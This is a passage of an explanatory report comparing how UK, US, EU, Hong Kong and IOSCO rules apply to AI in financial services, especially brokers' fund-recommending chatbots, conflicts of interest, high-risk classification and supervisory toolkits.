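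On 19 October 2026, before the committee's deadline, the FCA published its promised guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice from its supervision and testing schemes. Latham & Watkins identifies three areas of focus: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Examples are easier to use than principles, but a broker whose chatbot resembles none of them still has to work out how the existing rules apply.

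The guidance also warns of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (MLex, 2026) reports that in April the FCA had published findings from its contact with about 140 firms. The firms found it hard to assess whether their suppliers' use of AI fitted their own risk frameworks, a difficulty that also applies to brokers that rent their models.

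In November the FCA added a platform with real examples of AI use and a page on agents. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for financial firms, as well as for technology providers and social media platforms that develop agentic products for the sector. The FCA still has no separate AI rulebook, but it now publishes a good deal about how to interpret its existing rules.

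### What the SEC proposed

In July 2023 the SEC, then chaired by Gary Gensler, voted three to two to propose a rule on conflicts of interest in the use of predictive data analytics. The SEC feared that brokers and investment advisers would use software to steer investors towards whatever earned the firm the most.

The proposal defined "covered technology" as any analytical, technological or computational function, algorithm, model or similar process that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs" investment-related behaviour or outcomes. This definition covers a language model that recommends funds, but also many simpler tools.

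The proposal defined an "investor interaction" as engaging or communicating with an investor, including by providing information, soliciting business or managing the investor's account. It excluded purely administrative contact, such as help with a password, and contact solely to meet a legal obligation. For brokers, the definition covered only retail investors, while for advisers it covered all clients and investors in the funds they managed.

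A firm would have had to work through three steps:

1. Test the technology before launch, after material changes and periodically, and identify any way in which it took the firm's own interest into account.
2. Decide whether that put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's.
3. If it did, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

Neutralising could mean changing the data the software used or the weight it gave each factor, so that the firm's interest no longer came first. Firms would also have needed written policies, annual reviews and records.

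American securities law often lets a firm keep a conflict of interest if the firm discloses it. The SEC argued that disclosure would not work for conflicts involving AI models. A model may draw on huge datasets, change often and interact with an investor many times a day, so an accurate disclosure would be long, technical and soon out of date. The software can also learn how a particular investor reacts and adapt its messages, so investors may still be swayed even if they know the app is designed to get them to trade.

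### An app that profits from trading

Suppose a trading app charges no commission but earns 40 cents from a market maker for each trade a client makes. It tests a message reminding clients to review their savings plan against one telling them that a share they once looked at has risen 9% today. Clients who get the reminder average two trades a month, while those who get the share alert average three. The software is designed to increase trades, so it starts sending everyone the alert. With 100,000 clients, the firm earns $40,000 a month more than it would if everyone got the reminder.

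The basic mechanism is realistic. In an experiment the FCA published in 2024, push notifications in a mock trading app raised the number of trades by 11%.

The alerts would pass a test for hallucinations because the share did rise 9%, and the software is doing exactly what the firm asked of it. But the extra trades cost clients money through the gap between buying and selling prices, and possibly through tax and bad timing.

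Under the proposal, the software would have counted as covered technology because it optimises for investment behaviour, and each alert would have been an investor interaction. The software aims to increase trading, which earns the firm revenue, but nothing in its design checks whether the trades help the client. The firm would have had to stop the alerts or change the goal, perhaps to how many clients keep to their savings plans. Telling clients that the firm earns money when they trade would not have been enough.

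### Why the proposal failed

The most common objection to the SEC's proposal was that it was too broad. The SEC explained in the proposal that a spreadsheet could count as covered technology if a firm used it to turn historical correlations into recommendations on how to divide a portfolio. Critics, including the two commissioners who voted against the proposal, feared that firms would have to test and document ordinary tools that nobody considered dangerous. Some firms might have given up useful software to avoid the work, and small firms would have been least able to afford the testing.

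Opponents also asked why software needed a special rule when the SEC had settled how brokers should handle conflicts of interest only four years earlier. The rule would have required firms to remove conflicts in their software that a human adviser could often just disclose.

The SEC answered that software operates on a larger scale. A salesperson with a bad incentive can mislead a few dozen clients, whereas an app designed around the same incentive can mislead every client at once. The SEC also said that simple technology would need only simple evaluation. That is a reasonable reply to the objection about cost, but it does not explain why the rule had to include spreadsheets. A definition limited to systems that learn from investors' behaviour would have removed much of the opposition while still covering the trading app.

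The SEC's AI proposal also faced a legal problem. In June 2024, a federal appeals court struck down separate SEC rules for private fund advisers, holding that one of the statutory provisions behind them covers only retail customers. The AI proposal relied on the same provision, so the ruling threatened its parts on private funds, though probably not those on retail apps.

On 12 June 2025, under a new chair, Paul Atkins, the SEC withdrew the proposal together with 13 others. It gave very little explanation, saying that it did not intend to issue final rules and would publish a new proposal if it decided to act in any of these areas. It made no finding that the conflicts were harmless or that existing rules dealt with them. It is therefore unclear whether objections to the proposal's breadth, cost or legal basis led to the withdrawal.

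### The American rules that remain

Since June 2020, US brokers have had to follow Regulation Best Interest when they recommend an investment or strategy to a retail customer. The broker must understand the product's risks, rewards and costs, have a reasonable basis to believe the recommendation is in the customer's best interest, and not put its own interest first. It must also disclose material facts about the relationship, including conflicts of interest, and maintain policies for complying with the regulation.

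The regulation has two gaps in its coverage of software. First, it applies only to recommendations, and a message that a share has risen 9% may not count as one, depending on its wording and context. The proposal would have covered the message either way. Second, the regulation requires brokers to mitigate conflicts that tempt individual employees to put themselves first, but lets them simply disclose many of the firm's own conflicts. A chatbot has no financial interest of its own, so a bias that the firm has built into it may only need to be disclosed. The ban on recommendations that put the broker first still applies to the chatbot's recommendations.

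Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, made up of a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. An adviser must eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. If the SEC was right that clients can't follow a disclosure about a constantly changing model, they probably can't give informed consent to a conflict that involves one.

The SEC can also punish false claims about AI, often called AI washing. In March 2024 two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $400,000 in total over such claims. Delphia had falsely said it used its clients' data in AI that helped choose investments. These cases protect investors from firms that exaggerate their technology, but they do much less for the clients of a firm whose technology works.

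Since withdrawing the proposal, the SEC has paid more attention to AI in its inspections and its own operations. In August 2025, it created a task force to expand its internal use of AI. That November, in its examination priorities for 2026, it told firms to expect checks on whether their claims about AI were accurate and whether they supervised their AI tools properly. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, had reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply to any generative AI they build or buy.

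### Inaccurate tools and self-serving ones

The SFC's extra duties for high-risk uses mainly address inaccurate output, through accuracy tests, warnings and human review. The SEC's proposal addressed software that works as its owner intends, but for the owner's benefit. A regulator could adopt either approach without addressing the other problem.

If a broker's chatbot understates a fund's fee, the reviewer required by the SFC circular should catch the error. The SEC's proposal would have done little about such errors unless they favoured the firm. If the chatbot always picks whichever of five suitable funds earns the broker the most, and describes it correctly, a reviewer who checks facts will approve every answer. Hong Kong's general conduct rules do cover conflicts of interest, but the circular's additional safeguards would not reveal this one.

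### The chatbot in London and New York

In the UK, a broker's chatbot that considers a client's savings and recommends a particular fund gives a personal recommendation, which is regulated advice. The broker needs authorisation and must make sure the fund is suitable. Under the FCA's rulebook, using an automated system does not reduce that responsibility. The broker could instead offer targeted support, a newer service in which a firm makes recommendations designed for groups of people with common characteristics. The chatbot would then have to stay within the group's recommendation, which is difficult for a program that answers whatever the client types.

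If a broker's chatbot in New York suggests a fund to a customer, that suggestion is a recommendation under Regulation Best Interest. The broker has to supervise the chatbot and be able to justify the fund it chose.

| | UK rules | Current US rules | Withdrawn SEC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a person approve each answer? | No general requirement | No general requirement | No |
| Must the chatbot identify itself as AI each time? | No fixed warning, but clients need clear information | No fixed warning, but claims about AI must be true | No |
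| Can it favour funds that earn the broker more? | Not at the expense of suitability, fair value or good faith | Not if this puts the broker's interest first; the broker must disclose the conflict | Not if this puts the broker's interest first, even with disclosure |
| Who answers for the rented model? | The broker, and possibly a senior manager | The broker | The broker |

The UK deals with some of the conflict more directly than the withdrawn proposal would have. Since the end of 2012, the FCA's rules have banned firms that advise retail clients from taking commission from fund providers on new recommendations. A London broker's chatbot could still favour the broker's own funds, but a rival fund manager can't pay the broker to have the chatbot recommend its funds instead.

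Both countries would let the broker launch without a human reviewer, provided it could show that the chatbot gave good advice. This is harder to show with a rented model because the supplier can change it. A chatbot that the broker tested in March may behave noticeably differently by June, so the broker would be wise to insist on notice of updates and test each new version on the same set of client profiles.

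## What do the EU AI Act and IOSCO ask of financial firms?

If the broker launched its chatbot in Frankfurt, it would be subject to the EU AI Act, a law written specifically for AI that is binding in every member state and covers all sectors. But the Act does not treat recommending funds as a high-risk use, so the broker's heaviest duties would come from MiFID II, the EU's 2014 directive on investment services. IOSCO can't bind firms, and addresses its guidance to the regulators that supervise them.

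### Which financial uses are high-risk in the EU?

The Act sorts AI systems by use. It bans a few practices, such as manipulating people in ways likely to cause them significant harm. It imposes heavy duties on a list of high-risk uses and lighter transparency duties on systems such as chatbots. Most other AI systems face hardly any obligations. Companies that make general-purpose models, such as the one the broker rents, have separate duties.

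Two entries on the AI Act's high-risk list, Annex III, are aimed at private finance. One covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those that detect financial fraud. The other covers systems for risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes the full wording of both online.

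The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include investment advice, the SFC's main high-risk use. The Act's preamble suggests this is because a credit score can decide whether someone gets a loan, a home or a phone contract, and a biased model can repeat old patterns of discrimination. A poor fund recommendation may lose a client money, but it does not deny the client access to any of these.

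The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, explain how it interprets the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Under the draft, the credit-scoring entry does not cover a system that classifies customers to assess whether a product suits them, provided the result plays no part in judging their creditworthiness. The draft also excludes systems used solely to decide on margin credit, where clients borrow against their securities, because the Commission does not consider such credit an essential service.

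The Commission's guidelines are not law, but national authorities will start from them, so a firm that departs from them needs to document its reasons, as Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026) points out. The Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026 and does not appear to have published one by early December.

The broker could still make its chatbot high-risk by accident. According to William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services*, a whole system is high-risk if any one of its functions is. So a chatbot that recommends funds and also scores clients for personal loans would be high-risk in everything it does. The broker would be wise to build the loan feature as a separate system.

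A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk label if it only does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task, but never if it profiles people, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. A credit score is a profile almost by definition, so this exemption is of little use to lenders. The broker's chatbot arguably profiles its clients too, but that doesn't make it high-risk, because the profiling rule applies only to uses already on the list.

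### What would a bank have to do?

The EU AI Act gives separate duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses one under its authority, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A bank in Milan that builds and uses its own model to score mortgage applicants is both a provider and a deployer.

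As provider, the bank must manage the model's risks throughout its life, check the training data for errors and bias, write technical documentation and make sure the system keeps logs. The model has to be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The bank must also design it so that a person can understand its limits, override a score and switch it off. This is looser than the SFC's human-in-the-loop requirement, because nobody has to approve each score. The bank then assesses whether the system complies, without an outside certifier, and registers it in an EU database.

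As deployer, the bank must assign competent people to oversee the model, monitor its performance, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. Before first use, it must assess the effect on fundamental rights, for example whether the model gives lower scores to applicants from certain districts. Most private companies don't have to make this assessment, but the Act requires it from deployers of both listed financial uses. A rejected applicant can ask the bank to explain what part the model played in the decision.

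If the bank buys the model instead, the supplier normally takes on the provider's duties. If a provider builds its high-risk system on another company's model, the provider and the model's supplier must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The EU can put obligations on the supplier, while the SFC can only tell the firms it licenses to ask their suppliers questions.

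A financial institution that complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial law is deemed to meet most of the Act's requirement for a quality management system, as well as the deployer's duty to monitor. It can also keep the Act's documents and logs with the records that financial law already requires. These concessions don't cover the provider's duties to manage risk, monitor the system after launch and report serious incidents, and the institution still has to test the model.

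The bank would probably also deal with a supervisor it already knows. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the national authority that supervises a financial institution also enforces the Act for high-risk systems directly connected with its financial services. A member state may choose a different authority if it ensures coordination. Authorities that supervise banks in the eurozone's joint supervision system should give the European Central Bank any relevant information.

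The maximum fine for breaching most duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. The maximum rises to €35 million or 7% for banned practices. Small and medium-sized firms face the lower of the two figures in each case, so a broker with a turnover of €20 million that hid its use of AI could be fined at most €600,000.

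The Commission estimates that complying costs €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, according to Jordan Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. That is a small expense for the bank in Milan, but a more significant one for a lender with a dozen staff.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. It came into force six days before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. The technical standards for firms to follow were late, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to enforce the duties.

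| Date | What starts to apply | Whom it affects here |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices | The bank and the broker |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models | The broker's supplier |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | The broker |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI output, for systems already on the market before August 2026 | A broker with an older chatbot |
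| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III | The bank |

AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028.

The postponement matters beyond its 16 months because the Act largely exempts systems already in use when the high-risk duties take effect. If the Milan bank launches its model in November 2027, those duties will apply only once the bank significantly changes the design. Lenders therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and change their models as little as possible afterwards. The exemption could last for years, though probably not forever, because a credit model eventually goes out of date if it isn't redesigned.

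### The chatbot in Frankfurt

The broker rents its language model but puts the chatbot into service under its own name. That probably makes the broker the provider of the chatbot under the EU AI Act, while the technology company is the provider of the underlying model. The SFC's broad definition of development leads to much the same result in Hong Kong.

As provider, the broker must tell clients clearly, no later than their first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act does not require repeated disclosure or a warning about errors, as the SFC does. The EU rule spares daily users of the chatbot from repeated notices, but clients may forget a notice they saw months earlier.

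Since August 2025, the Act has required makers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models documentation of what they can and can't do, which the broker would not get in Hong Kong. Many open-source models are exempt. The documentation gives the broker a starting point for its own tests, though it won't show whether the chatbot recommends suitable funds.

The rule that puts financial supervisors in charge covers high-risk systems, and the chatbot is not one, so which authority checks the disclosure depends on how each country has divided supervision. If the broker bought a finished chatbot from the company that made the model, the Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, would generally supervise that company.

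Most of the client's protection comes from MiFID II. Before recommending a fund, a firm must find out the client's investment experience, financial situation, ability to bear losses, aims and tolerance for risk. The client in the test case hasn't said enough, so the chatbot would have to ask more questions, including when the client needs the money. If the client won't answer, the chatbot must not recommend anything. The firm must also give a retail client a written statement, before the purchase, of how the advice fits their circumstances.

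The detailed rules under MiFID II hold a firm fully responsible for suitability even when it gives advice through an automated system. Unlike the SFC's Code of Conduct, these rules are law.

On 30 May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national securities regulators, issued a statement on how MiFID II applies to AI in retail investment services. The statement created no new duties. ESMA expects a firm's management body to understand how the firm uses AI and to answer for its decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them. Firms should test their systems for accuracy and fairness, check the data that goes into them, examine their suppliers, train staff, and keep records of how they use AI and of any complaints about it. They should also tell clients when a chatbot is answering.

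ESMA's statement extends to staff who use public tools such as ChatGPT, with or without their managers' knowledge. That would include an analyst who relies on a chatbot's summary of a prospectus, a borderline case under the SFC's circular. In the EU, the firm has the same duty to give suitable advice however the analyst arrived at it, whether or not that use counts as high-risk.

As in the UK and the US, no general rule requires a person to read the chatbot's recommendation before the client does.

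### Why Hong Kong and the EU reach opposite results

The bank's credit-scoring model is high-risk under the EU AI Act. The SFC's circular does not cover it, because it is not a language model and the SFC does not regulate lending to home buyers. The circular does cover the fund chatbot, which is not high-risk under the EU AI Act.

Hong Kong's circular may cover a product that falls outside the EU's high-risk list. Suppose a broker uses a language model to read clients' bank statements and suggest how much each may borrow to buy shares. Financing share purchases is a regulated activity in Hong Kong, so a licensed corporation that did this would have to follow the circular. In the EU, the same system would not be high-risk under that list on the Commission's draft reading, because the loan is margin credit.

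These results differ because the two authorities have different purposes. The SFC protects investors, and its circular covers a technology that makes factual mistakes. The EU, which had already regulated investment advice in other laws, wrote the AI Act for the whole economy and concentrated on decisions that can exclude people from it. A firm that operates in Hong Kong and the EU can't use the same high-risk list for both. It needs an inventory that records the technology, the activity and the people affected for each system.

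### What IOSCO has recommended

IOSCO's members regulate more than 95% of the world's securities markets, but IOSCO does not license or fine firms. Its recommendations apply to a broker only when a national regulator adopts them.

In September 2021 it published guidance on AI for market intermediaries, such as brokers, and for asset managers. It set out six measures that regulators should consider imposing on firms. They line up closely with much of the SFC's circular:

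| Subject | IOSCO, 2021 | SFC, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior responsibility | Designated senior managers oversee AI, and someone senior with the right skills approves launches and major updates | Senior management ensures effective policies, controls and oversight |
| Testing | Test away from live systems before launch, then monitor continuously | Validate before approval and after material changes, then monitor |
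| Staff | Enough expertise to build and oversee AI, with compliance staff able to challenge it | Qualified staff from business, risk, compliance and technology |
| Suppliers | Oversee them under contracts with performance measures and remedies | Investigate and monitor them, and have a contingency plan |
| Disclosure | Give clients meaningful information about AI that affects their outcomes | For high-risk uses, disclose the AI and its possible errors at every interaction |
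| Data | Use data good and broad enough to prevent bias | Encrypt non-public data and keep sensitive information out of prompts |

IOSCO's six measures include neither the SFC's most distinctive requirement, a human in the loop, nor testing with reworded prompts. IOSCO wrote its guidance more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, when the typical concern was a trading or portfolio algorithm.

Ashley Alder, then the SFC's chief executive, chaired IOSCO's board when the guidance came out, so the SFC must have known it well. But the circular's resemblance to IOSCO's list doesn't prove that the SFC worked from it, because much of the list was already common practice. American banking regulators, for example, had called for independent validation of models in 2011.

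IOSCO returned to the subject in March 2025 with a consultation report on AI in capital markets, based on surveys of regulators and industry bodies, discussions with firms and other experts, and existing research. It found that firms were increasingly using AI to support decisions in areas such as automated advice, trading and research, and to strengthen compliance, particularly anti-money-laundering checks. CMS's *IOSCO* (2025) lists risks including weaknesses in models and data, dependence on outside suppliers, and the way people interact with AI. IOSCO also found that some regulators were applying existing rules while others were writing new ones. The report described practice and made no recommendations, so it is better evidence of regulators' concerns than of how often problems occurred.

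IOSCO followed up with a practical toolkit for supervisors on 25 May 2026. It covers AI systems, including generative and agentic AI, over their whole life, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026). Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized Issue 6 2026* (2026) describes the toolkit's three layers: risks that supervisors should consider, tools for examining firms, and indicators for tracking how firms use AI. The tools cover governance and risk management, suppliers, disclosure, and recordkeeping and reporting. A separate extract is designed for inspections.

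A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026) notes that the toolkit is non-binding and complements national rules without replacing them. An inspector visiting the broker might use the toolkit to ask who approved the chatbot, what the supplier's contract says about updates, and whether the broker can retrieve last month's conversations. The consequences of bad answers depend entirely on local law.

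IOSCO's next step is to review what firms do about governance, disclosure and recordkeeping. Its survey for the review closed on 26 June, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026).

### Can regulators keep up?

A toolkit helps inspectors only if they understand the answers they get. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, gives recent figures on regulators' own use of AI. It surveyed 628 organisations, including 130 central banks and other financial regulators. Of the regulators, 48% were only exploring AI for their own work or not engaged with it, 33% were piloting it and 18% were scaling it up. Among financial firms, 40% reported advanced adoption.

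When asked what held back their own use of AI, 48% of regulators cited a lack of training, 47% a lack of talent and 45% inadequate technology. These figures concern how regulators use AI, which isn't quite the same as how well they supervise it. An inspector doesn't need to use AI to notice that a broker never tested its chatbot. But an authority that can't hire people who understand language models will struggle to judge whether the broker's tests were adequate. This is a particular problem for regimes like Singapore's, where the supervisor has to check the firm's own risk rating.

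The Cambridge survey also found that 38% of regulators would place primary responsibility for AI on the regulated financial institution, compared with 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors. Firms and vendors more often preferred to decide responsibility case by case, which neither the SFC nor MAS would accept.
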